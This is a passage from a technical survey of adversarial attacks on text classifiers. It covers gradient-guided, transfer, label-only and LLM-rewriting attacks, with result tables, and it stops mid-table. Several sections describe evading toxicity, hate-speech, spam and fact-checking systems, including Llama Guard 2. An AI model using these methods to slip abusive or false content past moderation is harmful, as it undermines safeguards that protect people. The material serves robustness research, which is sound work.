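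GBDA has some practical drawbacks. It can only replace tokens, because inserting or deleting one would shift every later row of the table. The table is also very large for the few changes that result, with about 1.2 million numbers for a 40-token news item. The language model has to use the same vocabulary as the target, so Guo and colleagues had to train one for BERT. An attack took about 20 seconds per text.

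### TextGrad: where to edit and what to insert

Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TEXTGRAD*, split the problem into two sets of variables. For each position i, a switch zᵢ is 1 if the attacker edits the token there and 0 otherwise. A second variable, uᵢⱼ, is 1 if candidate j is the chosen replacement at that position and 0 otherwise. The edit budget is now explicit, since the switches must add up to at most k.

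The candidates come from a masked language model, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. TextGrad gives this model the original sentence unmasked and takes the tokens it rates most likely at each position, so one pass supplies candidates for the whole text. The attack then removes word fragments and any antonyms listed in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. It edits only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that are not stop-words. With 50 candidates per position, a 40-token text needs 2,040 variables, compared with 1.2 million for GBDA.

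To use gradients, TextGrad lets the switches and choices take any value between 0 and 1 and treats them as probabilities. At each step it draws 20 sets of edits from these probabilities, runs the 20 resulting texts through the classifier, and averages the gradients. Unlike GBDA, it always gives the classifier real tokens. It is still approximate, because it uses the gradient computed for each 0-or-1 choice to update the probability that the choice was drawn from.

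The loss has two parts. The attack part is the margin loss with κ set to zero, so it switches off as soon as the prediction changes. The other part charges for lost fluency:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{reg}} = \sum_i z_i \sum_j u_{ij} \big( \ell_{\mathrm{mlm}}(s_{ij}) - \ell_{\mathrm{mlm}}(x_i) \big) .$$

Here xᵢ is the original token, sᵢⱼ is the j-th candidate for that position, and ℓ_mlm measures how unlikely a token is there under the masked language model. Only edited positions contribute to the total, and an edit that makes the sentence more predictable lowers it.

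Each step moves the probabilities against the gradient g with step size η, then pulls them back to permitted values:

$$\tilde{z}_t = \Pi\big(\tilde{z}_{t-1} - \eta \, g_t\big) .$$

The operation Π projects onto the closest point that satisfies the constraints, which gives projected gradient descent (PGD) its name. Suppose the budget is one edit in a three-word text, and a step leaves the switches at 0.9, 0.6 and −0.1. Raising the negative value to zero gives a total of 1.5, which is over budget. Π subtracts the same amount from every switch, here 0.25, and sets anything negative to zero. This gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 1. The next draws will edit the first word about two-thirds of the time and the second about one-third. The same procedure keeps each position's replacement probabilities adding up to 1.

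After 20 steps, TextGrad draws 20 final texts. Among those that fool the classifier, it keeps the one with the lowest GPT-2 perplexity. If none succeeds, it restarts from different initial values, up to ten times.

### The comparison on film reviews

Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with seven other attacks. Three of them, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE, are standard baselines that search by querying the classifier and use no gradients.

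*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) describes TextFooler as deleting each word in turn to find those the classifier relies on most. It then replaces them with synonyms from a table of word embeddings, and the replacements must pass a similarity check by the Universal Sentence Encoder.

BERT-Attack uses BERT as a masked language model to generate replacements from the original sentence, without masking any words. It starts with the most influential words and tries up to 48 candidates for each.

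BAE also uses BERT, but hides the word before generating replacements. The candidates fit the sentence, but this step does not favour words with the same meaning as the hidden one.

The remaining attacks were HotFlip, GBDA, BBA (which uses Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing the next query) and a greedy search that Hou and colleagues built from TextGrad's candidates. The table below shows results against BERT trained on SST-2, the two-category version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Every attack except GBDA could change at most 25% of the words, and the query-based attacks could make up to 2,000 queries per text. Lower perplexity means more fluent text.

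| Attack | Uses gradients | Success rate | Perplexity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | Yes | 93.5% | 266 | 3.65 |
| Greedy search, TextGrad's candidates | No | 87.8% | 428 | |
| BAE | No | 86.6% | 287 | 1.15 |
| BERT-Attack | No | 86.4% | 411 | 1.69 |
| BBA | No | 86.0% | 421 | 9.41 |
| GBDA | Yes | 85.7% | 314 | 11.44 |
| TextFooler | No | 82.8% | 431 | 1.03 |
| HotFlip | Yes | 56.1% | 278 | |

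HotFlip, greedy search and TextGrad generated candidates the same way, so comparing them shows what the search contributes. HotFlip ranks candidates by the slope at the current text and succeeded 56.1% of the time. Greedy search runs the classifier on the candidates and succeeded 87.8% of the time. On two bigger relatives of BERT, HotFlip's success rate fell to 23.3% (RoBERTa-large) and 18.4% (the largest ALBERT model), while greedy search stayed at 91.1% and 88.5%. A single slope estimate evidently predicted the effect of word swaps poorly in these models.

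The gain from TextGrad's joint optimisation is smaller than its lead in the table. Without restarts, TextGrad succeeded on 90.3% of the reviews, only 2.5 points more than greedy search. On QNLI, a dataset that asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question, it succeeded less often than greedy search, at 65.3% against 68.0%. Removing the random draws as well reduced its success on SST-2 to 78.3%. Much of TextGrad's advantage therefore depends on sampling several sets of edits at each step and making several attempts.

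TextGrad's advantage in fluency comes partly from how it picks the final text. It selects for low perplexity under GPT-2, and Hou and colleagues measured perplexity with a larger version of the same model. An attack that did not select this way would tend to score worse even if its texts read equally well. TextGrad was also not the strongest attack in every test. On AG News with BERT as the target, BBA succeeded on 74.7% of texts and TextGrad on 74.5%, and BBA's texts had less than half the perplexity.

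### How much depends on the edit budget

The 25% limit is a choice, and changing it alters the results more than changing the attack does. Hou and colleagues repeated the SST-2 experiment with six limits on the share of words an attack could change. They left out GBDA because it has no such limit to adjust.

| Attack | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 31.6% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 93.5% | 95.8% |
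| BAE | 20.1% | 53.6% | 70.5% | 81.3% | 86.6% | 89.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 19.4% | 44.0% | 72.4% | 84.9% | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| TextFooler | 14.6% | 42.7% | 62.8% | 75.4% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| HotFlip | 9.3% | 27.5% | 39.8% | 49.7% | 56.1% | 60.0% |

In a 20-word review, a 5% limit allows one changed word and a 25% limit allows five. The same BERT model resisted TextGrad on about two-thirds of the reviews at the 5% limit, but on fewer than one in fifteen at 25%. TextFooler's success rate at a 25% limit (82.8%) is much higher than TextGrad's at 10% (56.8%), even though TextGrad is stronger at every limit in the table. A developer therefore has to decide how many words a real attacker could change without being noticed before testing whether a classifier is robust.

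At the tightest limit, TextGrad flipped the classifier's label on fewer than a third of the reviews. Its replacement words had to be likely in context and could not be antonyms. Xu and colleagues' single-word attack, which had looser rules, flipped more than nine in ten.

### Why the same attack scores 97% and 70%

In Guo and colleagues' results, GBDA has a success rate of 97.4% against BERT on AG News. Hou and colleagues report 70.3% for GBDA, also against BERT on AG News. Hou and colleagues' 25% limit can't explain the difference, because they ran GBDA without a limit.

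The settings in their appendix are a likely explanation. They kept GBDA's published step size, number of steps and fluency weight, but set the similarity weight λ_sim to 200 for most datasets, including AG News, and to 50 for SST-2. They write that a small weight produced edited texts of very low quality. Guo and colleagues had tuned this weight between 20 and 200, so 200 is the strictest setting in their range. When Guo and colleagues tested how well the edits worked on other models, using AG News, they tried weights of 10, 20 and 50. The higher values made the attack less aggressive and increased the number of attempts it needed. A weight of 200 would make both effects much stronger.

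The stricter weight may not be the only cause, because the query-based attacks also scored much lower in Hou and colleagues' comparison. The left-hand figures below are calculated from the after-attack accuracies that Guo and colleagues list.

| Attack on BERT, AG News | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 97.4% | 70.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 88.9% | 62.4% |
| TextFooler | 86.8% | 59.4% |
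| BAE | 86.3% | 68.0% |

Those three attacks have no λ_sim, so the most obvious possible explanations for their lower figures are the word limit and the cap on queries. The two teams also attacked different copies of BERT, one downloaded ready-trained and the other trained by Hou and colleagues, which could have lowered all four figures. Nobody has rerun the attacks changing one factor at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Neither 97% nor 70% measures BERT's robustness on news items in general, because each figure holds only for one set of rules about which edits are acceptable.

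Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, provide a cleaner demonstration, because they changed the allowed replacements and kept the rest of the attack fixed. Their method searches in the space of embeddings. It adds a small vector e* to the text's embeddings and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

$$\lVert e^* \rVert_p + c \cdot g(x') ,$$

where the first term keeps the change small, g falls as the classifier goes wrong, and c balances the two. After each step, the attack replaces each token with the permitted substitute whose embedding is closest to the adjusted one. In one review, replacing "experienced" with "skilled" in a remark about hiring sales staff changed BERT's rating from most negative to most positive.

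The permitted substitutes could be misspellings, WordNet synonyms, or words that BERT represents similarly in the same context. The target was a BERT model that assigns each Yelp review one of five ratings.

| Permitted substitutes | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 42.4% | 4.7% |
| WordNet synonyms | 84.6% | 6.7% |
| Neighbours in BERT's embedding space | 91.3% | 4.7% |
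| All three | 97.6% | 4.3% |

The success rate ranged from 42% to 98% with the same model, texts and search method. The share of words changed barely varied, so the number of edits alone would not have revealed the difference. HotFlip succeeded on 71.5% of the reviews but changed 14.9% of the words. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the attacks could make the model choose the rating furthest from the true one. SemAttack with all three kinds of substitute succeeded on 93.8% of reviews, compared with 24.0% for HotFlip.

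### Gradient-guided attacks on newer classifiers

Researchers still use these ideas, although mostly on modest-sized models. A2T, a common choice, uses the gradient only to choose which words to change, and then tries synonyms for them. TextFooler chooses the words by deleting them instead. Turbal and colleagues trained ten models, from BERT to Google's Gemma 2B and Microsoft's Phi-2, to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias, and then ran both attacks on them. On GPT-2 Large, trained to detect gender bias, A2T succeeded on 25.4% of texts and TextFooler on 66.7%. The two attacks check similarity with different models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the gradient.

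*WADBERT* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a classifier that detects malicious web requests. Of the five attacks tested, a variant of A2T called A2T-MLM had the highest success rate on both datasets, and TextFooler had the lowest. A2T-MLM takes its replacements from a masked language model, whereas the A2T that Turbal and colleagues used takes them from word embeddings, as TextFooler does. Together with the SemAttack results, this suggests that which replacements an attack can choose from can matter more than how it ranks the words. The classifier kept between 63% and 84% accuracy under the five attacks. However, some of the edited requests may no longer have worked as web attacks, because similarity scores designed for sentences do not check whether a web request is still valid.

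In a test closer to current use, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked classifiers that detect toxic comments. They used the PGD version of BERT-Attack from *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024). This attack adjusts the text's embeddings by gradient steps, keeps the change to each number within a fixed bound, and uses BERT to convert the result into real tokens. In one example, changing "observations" to "terms" in "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" made a classifier label the comment non-toxic.

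They ran the attack on 7,400 texts per classifier, from either Jigsaw, a set of comments by Wikipedia users, or ToxiGen, a set of GPT-3-generated statements about minority groups. It succeeded on 67.9% of the Jigsaw texts against BERT and 32.6% against RoBERTa. On ToxiGen the figures were 69.1% and 60.8%. The attack used BERT to generate replacements for both classifiers, so the researchers note that the results may understate RoBERTa's weakness.

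According to the abstract, such edits can reduce the best toxicity classifiers to "near-zero accuracy". For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, that accuracy is 0.21%, but it appears to be measured only on the 2,415 of 7,400 comments where the attack succeeded. Accuracy on those comments is bound to be close to zero, because they were selected for being misclassified. After-attack accuracy should be measured on all the comments. RoBERTa labelled about 94% of the unedited comments correctly, so if every successful attack was on one of those, its accuracy after the attack would be about 62%.

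Furniturewala and Zubiaga also attacked Llama Guard 2, a language model from Meta that classifies text as "safe" or "unsafe". It has 8 billion parameters, more than sixty times as many as the BERT and RoBERTa models in their study. The attack succeeded 80.5% of the time on ToxiGen, a higher rate than against any of the smaller models. But Meta did not train Llama Guard 2 on this dataset, and it labelled only 69.2% of the unedited statements correctly, so the higher rate may reflect a poor fit to the task as much as any weakness of large classifiers.

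Soft tokens like GBDA's also have a use in measuring how exposed a text is before anyone attacks it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, compare how two models respond to the same small change in a text. One is the classifier under attack, and the other is a reference model that judges whether the meaning has changed. For a direction of change u, they define the index

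$$\lambda^*(x) = \max_{u \neq 0} \frac{u^{\top} A \, u}{u^{\top} B \, u} .$$

The numerator is the squared distance that the classifier's internal representation moves for a small step along u, and the denominator is the same quantity for the reference model. A high value means that some rewording moves the classifier's representation a long way but barely moves the reference model's. If the attacker may move the reference embedding by at most η, the classifier's representation can move by up to η√λ*. With η = 0.1 and λ* = 25, it can move by up to 0.5, enough to flip a prediction if the boundary between categories lies 0.3 away in the same direction.

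They set out a test of the theory on FinBERT, which classifies sentiment in financial news. Like HotFlip's estimate, the index describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a text. It also depends on a reference model that may miss a change in meaning. Unlike a success rate, however, it separates how easily a text can change the classifier's output from how well a particular search finds the words to do it.

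Other recent attacks do not use gradients. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a method by Türetken and Leippold that prompts GPT-4o to paraphrase financial sentences. This requires no optimisation and, unlike GBDA and TextGrad, can restructure a whole sentence. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) restrict the attacker further, to seeing only the label that the classifier returns, which they call the most realistic setting. Their attack looks for small groups of words that keep the prediction from changing.

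## Attacks on systems whose gradients are hidden

A company that offers a spam filter or toxicity detector as an online service normally shows outsiders only the classifier's outputs, so they cannot compute its gradients, and there is little evidence that they try. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) argues that actual attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

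In slides for a conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) say they found no incident stemming from adversarial examples or gradient computations in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They also examined data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 its detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

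The design of real systems adds further obstacles. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including repeated test queries, and the system does not return its verdict instantly. An attacker has to get past every layer and cannot easily tell which edit helped. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the same objection for software that monitors network traffic for intruders, and concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks are burdensome and bring little benefit there.

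This evidence has gaps. An edited text doesn't show how its author found the edit, so incident reports would rarely mention gradients even if attackers used them. The phishing data covered only pages that left the detector uncertain, so any phishing page it confidently classified as legitimate would be missing. The slides' conclusion on whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

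The slides also describe a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Hiding the gradients did not keep these teams out, which supports the claim that attackers can do without them. The important questions for a developer are whether damaging edits exist and how easily an outsider can find them.

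### Edits that carry over from another model

Guo and colleagues also used GBDA for a transfer attack. They optimised its table of token probabilities on a GPT-2 classifier, sampled up to 1,000 texts from it, and submitted them to a BERT classifier until it misclassified one. BERT returned only labels in this attack, whereas the three rival attacks in the table below searched on BERT directly and had access to its confidence scores.

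| Attack on BERT, AG News | Access to BERT | Accuracy after attack | Average queries | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, optimised on BERT | Full | 2.5% | | 0.82 |
| GBDA, optimised on GPT-2 | Labels | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | Scores | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 |
| TextFooler | Scores | 12.6% | 357 | 0.57 |
| BAE | Scores | 13.0% | 419 | 0.75 |

BERT's accuracy before the attacks was 95.1%, so the transfer attack succeeded on about 91% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly. The average of 107 queries probably overstates how many a successful attack needed. If each failed text counts as 1,000 queries, failures account for 88 of the 107, and a successful attack took about 20 queries. The same GPT-2 tables also worked on other models, reducing accuracy on AG News from 94.7% to 7.5% for ALBERT and from 94.7% to 10.7% for RoBERTa.

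Edits that transfer to another model tend to be heavier, and heavier edits are more likely to change what the text says. When Guo and colleagues attacked GPT-2 directly, the edited news items had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, compared with 0.69 for the texts they transferred to BERT. Relaxing the similarity penalty made transfer easier, so a strict requirement to preserve meaning would weaken it.

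Transfer probably works because different models learn the same associations between words and categories. Guo and colleagues suggest that their tables capture failures common to many transformers. In this test, the two classifiers had also learned the task from the same news items. An attacker usually has to guess a commercial service's training data, so transfer should be harder there. Models also split words into tokens differently, so an edit that depends on one model's tokens may have no equivalent in another.

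Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, add a geometric explanation of why some edits fool other models and some don't. An edited text may fool the attacker's model only because it falls in a narrow region where that model errs, and a slightly different model may classify it correctly. If nearby variants of the text also fool the attacker's model, the edit is more likely to fool other models. Their attack therefore changes a few more words in each candidate and favors candidates that still fool the attacker's model. But this step raised the success rate against BERT on AG News only from 58.4% to 58.8%, so it offers little support for the explanation.

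### Tests on commercial services

The first tests on commercial services used simple misspellings. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) attacked sentiment and toxicity classifiers, including services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. When the gradients were hidden, the method found the sentences and words that most affected the confidence scores, then replaced words with small misspellings or near-synonyms. It succeeded on 100% of the IMDB film reviews it tried against Amazon's and Microsoft's services. In one example, Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, rated a comment 92% toxic, then 78% non-toxic after its swear words were misspelled. Texts made to fool the researchers' own offline models also fooled several online services. The companies replied that they would fix the problems in their next versions.

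These results are history, since the services have changed since 2018. SEP-Attack provides a more recent test, on the sentiment services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. It uses four surrogates, which are models that the attacker runs in place of the target: ALBERT, RoBERTa and two older kinds of network. It needs their confidence scores but not their gradients. For an edited text x′ with correct label y, it computes

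$$\delta(x') = \sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \Big( p_n(y \mid x') - \max_{k \neq y} p_n(k \mid x') \Big) ,$$

where pₙ is the confidence of surrogate n and wₙ is its weight. A low δ means that the surrogates lean towards a wrong answer. Suppose two surrogates, each with a weight of 0.5, give the correct label of a two-way task 60% and 30%. Their margins are 0.2 and −0.4, so δ is −0.1.

The attack swaps in synonyms that lower δ and, by design, makes more changes than its limit allows. It then restores the original words whose replacements contribute least until the text is back within the limit, which corrects some errors in its first ranking of the words. Liu and colleagues repeat the search with several sets of weights to get varied candidates, and submit the best ten to the target.

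On 100 randomly chosen Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google Cloud and 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud, using at most ten queries per review. The best of four attacks allowed up to 100 queries per review reached 37.1% on Google and 59.8% on Alibaba. Two earlier transfer methods, also limited to ten queries, reached at most 18.6% on either service. The percentages are consistent with a small sample of about 97 correctly classified reviews on Google and 92 on Alibaba. SEP-Attack's lead over the best 100-query attack is therefore only about four reviews on Alibaba, but its lead on Google is much too large to be due to chance.

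The comparison included TextBugger, which had a 100% success rate against Amazon and Microsoft in 2018. Limited to 100 queries, it succeeded on 56.5% of reviews on Alibaba and 17.5% on Google. The services, reviews and query limit all differ from the earlier test, so the lower figures aren't evidence that commercial classifiers have become more robust. SEP-Attack's results show that ten queries can be enough, so a query limit is a weak defence by itself.

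Liu and colleagues also attacked language models instructed to classify the texts. SEP-Attack succeeded on 64.4% of Yelp reviews against GPT-3.5 and 65.0% against Llama 3 8B. On AG News, the figures were 32.3% and 38.7%. Both models are older or smaller than the best available now. The experiments measured only success rate, so they don't show how many of the edited texts kept their meaning.

### Learning from the target's answers

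An attacker who can query the target can also train a model to attack it. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to do more of whatever earns a reward. The attacker is a BERT masked language model that proposes replacement tokens, and its reward is the drop in the target's confidence in the correct label. In one example, a target BERT model was 92% confident that one sentence followed from another. Changing the second sentence's final full stop to the letter "g" made the target answer "neutral" with 58% confidence. Its confidence in the original answer was then at most 42%, so the reward was at least 0.50.

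The attacker cannot compute how the target's confidence depends on the text, but can compute how the attacking model's own choices depend on its parameters θ. The training step uses only the latter:

$$\nabla_\theta R \;\approx\; \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} r(x_i', x_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log A_\theta(x_i' \mid x_i) .$$

Here R is the average reward, b is the number of texts in the batch, and A is the probability that the attacking model produces the edited text x′ from the original x. A step in this direction makes each edit more likely in proportion to its reward. With enough examples, the attacking model learns which tokens tend to mislead this target.

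Chen and colleagues tested the attack on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Changing at most three tokens reduced the BERT classifiers' accuracy to 2.0% on one dataset and to 0.9% and 0.8% on two versions of another. The attack needed 13 to 16 queries per text on average, while TextFooler used 60 to 86 and left accuracy at 4.0% to 9.6%.

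The query counts exclude the queries used in training, when the attacking model learned from the same classifiers it later attacked. To attack a hidden service, the attacker would have to send those queries to the service too, and would need confidence scores in return. Training also accounts for little of the success, since an untrained version of the attack reduced accuracy to between 2.1% and 5.7%. In the final configuration, the reward did not account for meaning at all, which matters on inference tasks because replacing a word or two can easily change the correct answer.

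### Searching with labels alone

Many services return only a label, which gives the attacker much less to go on. Until the label changes, a nearly successful edit looks the same as a useless one. PivotAttack, which Liang and colleagues designed for this setting, gets more out of each query by first finding the words that hold the label in place. For a set of words S, it estimates

$$p_S = \Pr\big( f(z) = f(x) \big) ,$$

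where f is the classifier, x is the original text and z is a copy in which the words in S stay but others are randomly masked. If p_S is close to 1, those words are enough to fix the answer. In the film-review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" was not quite enough, but keeping "great" and "character" was. The attack builds up such a set one word at a time and spends its queries on the sets whose estimates are still uncertain. It then replaces the words in the set with close neighbours from a table of word embeddings.

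Liang and colleagues ran the attack on five datasets, allowing 100 queries per text. The targets included small language models from Alibaba (Qwen2.5) and Google (Gemma 3). "Zero-shot" means the model followed an instruction without being trained on the task.

| Target | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7% (Yelp) | 47.5% (film reviews) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained on the task | 3.9% (Yelp) | 46.2% (Yahoo) |
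| Qwen2.5 1.5B, zero-shot | 16.1% (Yelp) | 93.5% (Yahoo) |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 34.9% (Amazon) | 88.7% (Yahoo) |

The highest figure probably reflects the classifier more than the attack. All seven rival methods also succeeded on more than 82% of the Yahoo texts against zero-shot Qwen2.5, which suggests that its answers on that dataset were already unstable. By contrast, almost every attack on Yelp reviews failed against models trained on the task.

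That resistance depends heavily on the limit of 100 queries. When Liang and colleagues gave LeapAttack, an older label-only method, 100 queries against BERT, it succeeded on 24.4% of texts in SNLI, an inference dataset. Chen and colleagues list a result for the same method, dataset and type of model with 1,000 queries, in which BERT's accuracy fell to 1.3%. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the gap is too large to treat a low success rate at 100 queries as evidence of robustness. Limiting queries makes these attacks much harder, as long as the attacker cannot spread the queries over many accounts.

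### Language models that rewrite the text

Large language models can propose a plausible rewrite before seeing any feedback. *From Insight to Exploit* describes an attack in which a language model gives a likely reason for the target's label, writes instructions for changing that label, and then follows them. A further prompt scores how similar the result is to the original. If the label has not changed or the similarity is too low, the process repeats, up to eight times.

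With GPT-4o as the attacker and Llama 3 70B as the hidden target, the attack succeeded on 93.1% of hate speech, 60.9% of false political claims, 53.0% of toxic comments, and 53.1% and 47.8% of the messages in two spam datasets. An earlier method that applied fixed kinds of typo, synonym swap and paraphrase succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts against either model, so adapting the rewrite to the target made a large difference. When GPT-4o performed every step, an attack cost about seven cents per text.

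The classifier labeled some of these successful rewrites correctly. The paper acknowledges that rewritten hate speech and toxic comments often became less aggressive, that spam often lost its links and phone numbers, and that rewritten false claims sometimes gained fictional scenarios. If a rewrite removes the abuse from a message, the new label may be correct. In the paper's transfer tests, between 68% and 100% of the successful rewrites also succeeded against other classifiers, but those classifiers may also have labeled the softened texts correctly.

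In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked fact-checking systems that search for evidence before judging a claim true or false. One instance of GPT-4o rewrote each claim, and another revised the rewriting instructions after each failure. The attack had access only to the system's verdict and was limited to ten attempts per claim. For comparison, they also developed word and character edits against a RoBERTa surrogate and transferred them to the fact-checking systems.

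| Fact-checking system | Best transferred edits | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ICL | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ClaimBuster | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

ClaimBuster is an older system that looks up claims by matching words, so it often finds no match for a reworded claim. The researchers counted the reply "not enough info" as an error. The other three systems use language models and web search.

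The table probably understates how well transferred edits work. Those attacks were also limited to ten queries, even though their queries went to the surrogate, which an attacker can query without limit. The claims averaged about 103 characters, or perhaps 17 words, so TextFooler would have used up its ten queries before it finished ranking the words. The results still suggest that transfer is less reliable against a whole system than against a single classifier, since an edit that fools RoBERTa may not change which evidence a web search finds.

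Successful rewrites tended to add words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". These words weaken a claim, so the rewrite can be true when the original is false. Each rewrite had to meet two similarity thresholds and pass a check by GPT-4o, but nobody has yet checked the final texts by hand. Bethany and colleagues also tried simplifying each text with GPT-4o before passing it to the fact-checker. This cut the attack's success rate from 30.4% to 10.6% on ICL and roughly halved it on Verifact and Perplexity. They did not report how well an attacker who expected the simplification would do.

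### What access to the weights still adds

Even if outsiders can succeed without gradients, developers have reason to test with white-box attacks too, mainly because these come closer to the worst case. In the GBDA tests, edits computed on BERT itself did more damage than edits computed on GPT-2 and stayed closer to the original texts.

HotFlip performed poorly compared with greedy search, so using gradients does not guarantee the strongest attack. But a developer with full access can run attacks with and without gradients, while an outsider cannot use the target's gradients and pays for every query.

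Gradients also make the search less work. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses GCG, which picks promising changes by gradient and then tests them, like the attacks in the previous sections that shortlist tokens. The paper answers the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients by assuming that they would run much the same search with randomly chosen changes. Under that assumption, hiding the gradients makes the search more work but does not remove the weaknesses. The assumption is a simplification, since phishing experts and language models do not choose their edits at random.

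Work on images has shown that a failed gradient attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences that make gradients useless to an attacker and developed three ways to get round such defences. These broke seven of the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

Finally, the gradients may not stay hidden. Liu and colleagues call white-box attacks impractical in most real settings, but useful for internal testing and when developers share models. Anyone can download BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, and if a developer publishes a classifier built on one of them, every user has white-box access. Private weights can also leak or be stolen. An attacker with a copy can search offline for as long as they like, so the service's query limits and monitoring apply only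 to the finished text.

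## Human studies of whether the edits keep the meaning

The success rates in the previous sections also count edits that would change a human reader's answer, which are not real mistakes by the classifier. Suppose an attack flips 90% of correctly classified reviews, and readers still give the original label to only half of the edited texts. The attack has then caused real errors on 45% of the reviews:

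$$\text{valid success rate} = \text{success rate} \times \text{share of successful edits that keep the label} .$$

This figure is a minimum because most attacks stop soon after finding a text that fools the classifier. If that text is invalid, a longer search might have found a valid one. Making the rules stricter and running the attack again would measure the effect better.

### Tightening the rules until readers agree

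Morris and colleagues tested whether edits keep the meaning for two attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, the second of which evolves a population of edited texts. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 edited texts that had fooled a classifier and showed each one beside its original to ten paid crowd workers. The workers rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. One of TextFooler's edits changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

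Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two sentences are tend to give high scores whenever most of the words match, even if the meaning differs. Their own question was clearer, but on average still only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer.

They then built TFAdjusted, which searches the same way as TextFooler but has stricter rules, set with the help of more surveys. Replacement words needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. The whole texts needed a similarity of at least 0.98, the level at which workers agreed on average that the meaning was the same. A grammar checker also rejected any edit that added an error. The table shows results against BERT. The researchers did not collect ratings for the two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI.

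| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | | | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | | | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop came from the rule on word similarity. Without that rule, the success rate on IMDB rose back to 87.1%. Removing the rule on whole texts raised it to 45.0%, and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 15.0%.

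A weak search does not seem to explain the low success rates. Under the same strict rules, GeneticAttack's search used about 160 times as many queries as TextFooler's, but its success rate on the short film reviews was only 12.0%, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's. The rules may be too strict, though, because a threshold that makes the average edit acceptable also rejects some edits that readers would have accepted. The results cover only synonym swaps, so they don't show how BERT would handle misspellings or full paraphrases that keep the meaning.

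### How 378 readers judged nine attacks

Morris and colleagues asked whether the edits kept the meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, also asked what label readers would give the texts. They surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 film and business reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some edited by nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers.

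Each participant first saw five edited and five unedited texts, one at a time. They labelled each text positive or negative and judged whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw other edited texts next to the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well each edit kept the meaning.

Readers gave the original label to 71.9% of the edited texts and 88.8% of the unedited ones. The edits therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the edited texts, and the rest would probably have occurred anyway. The edits damaged more than 17% of the texts, however, since readers who can't tell whether a review is positive will still guess the original label half the time. The share damaged is about 22% if every damaging edit reversed the sentiment, and about 44% if every one left readers guessing.

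The averages hide large differences between the attacks.

| Attack | Type | Original label kept | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
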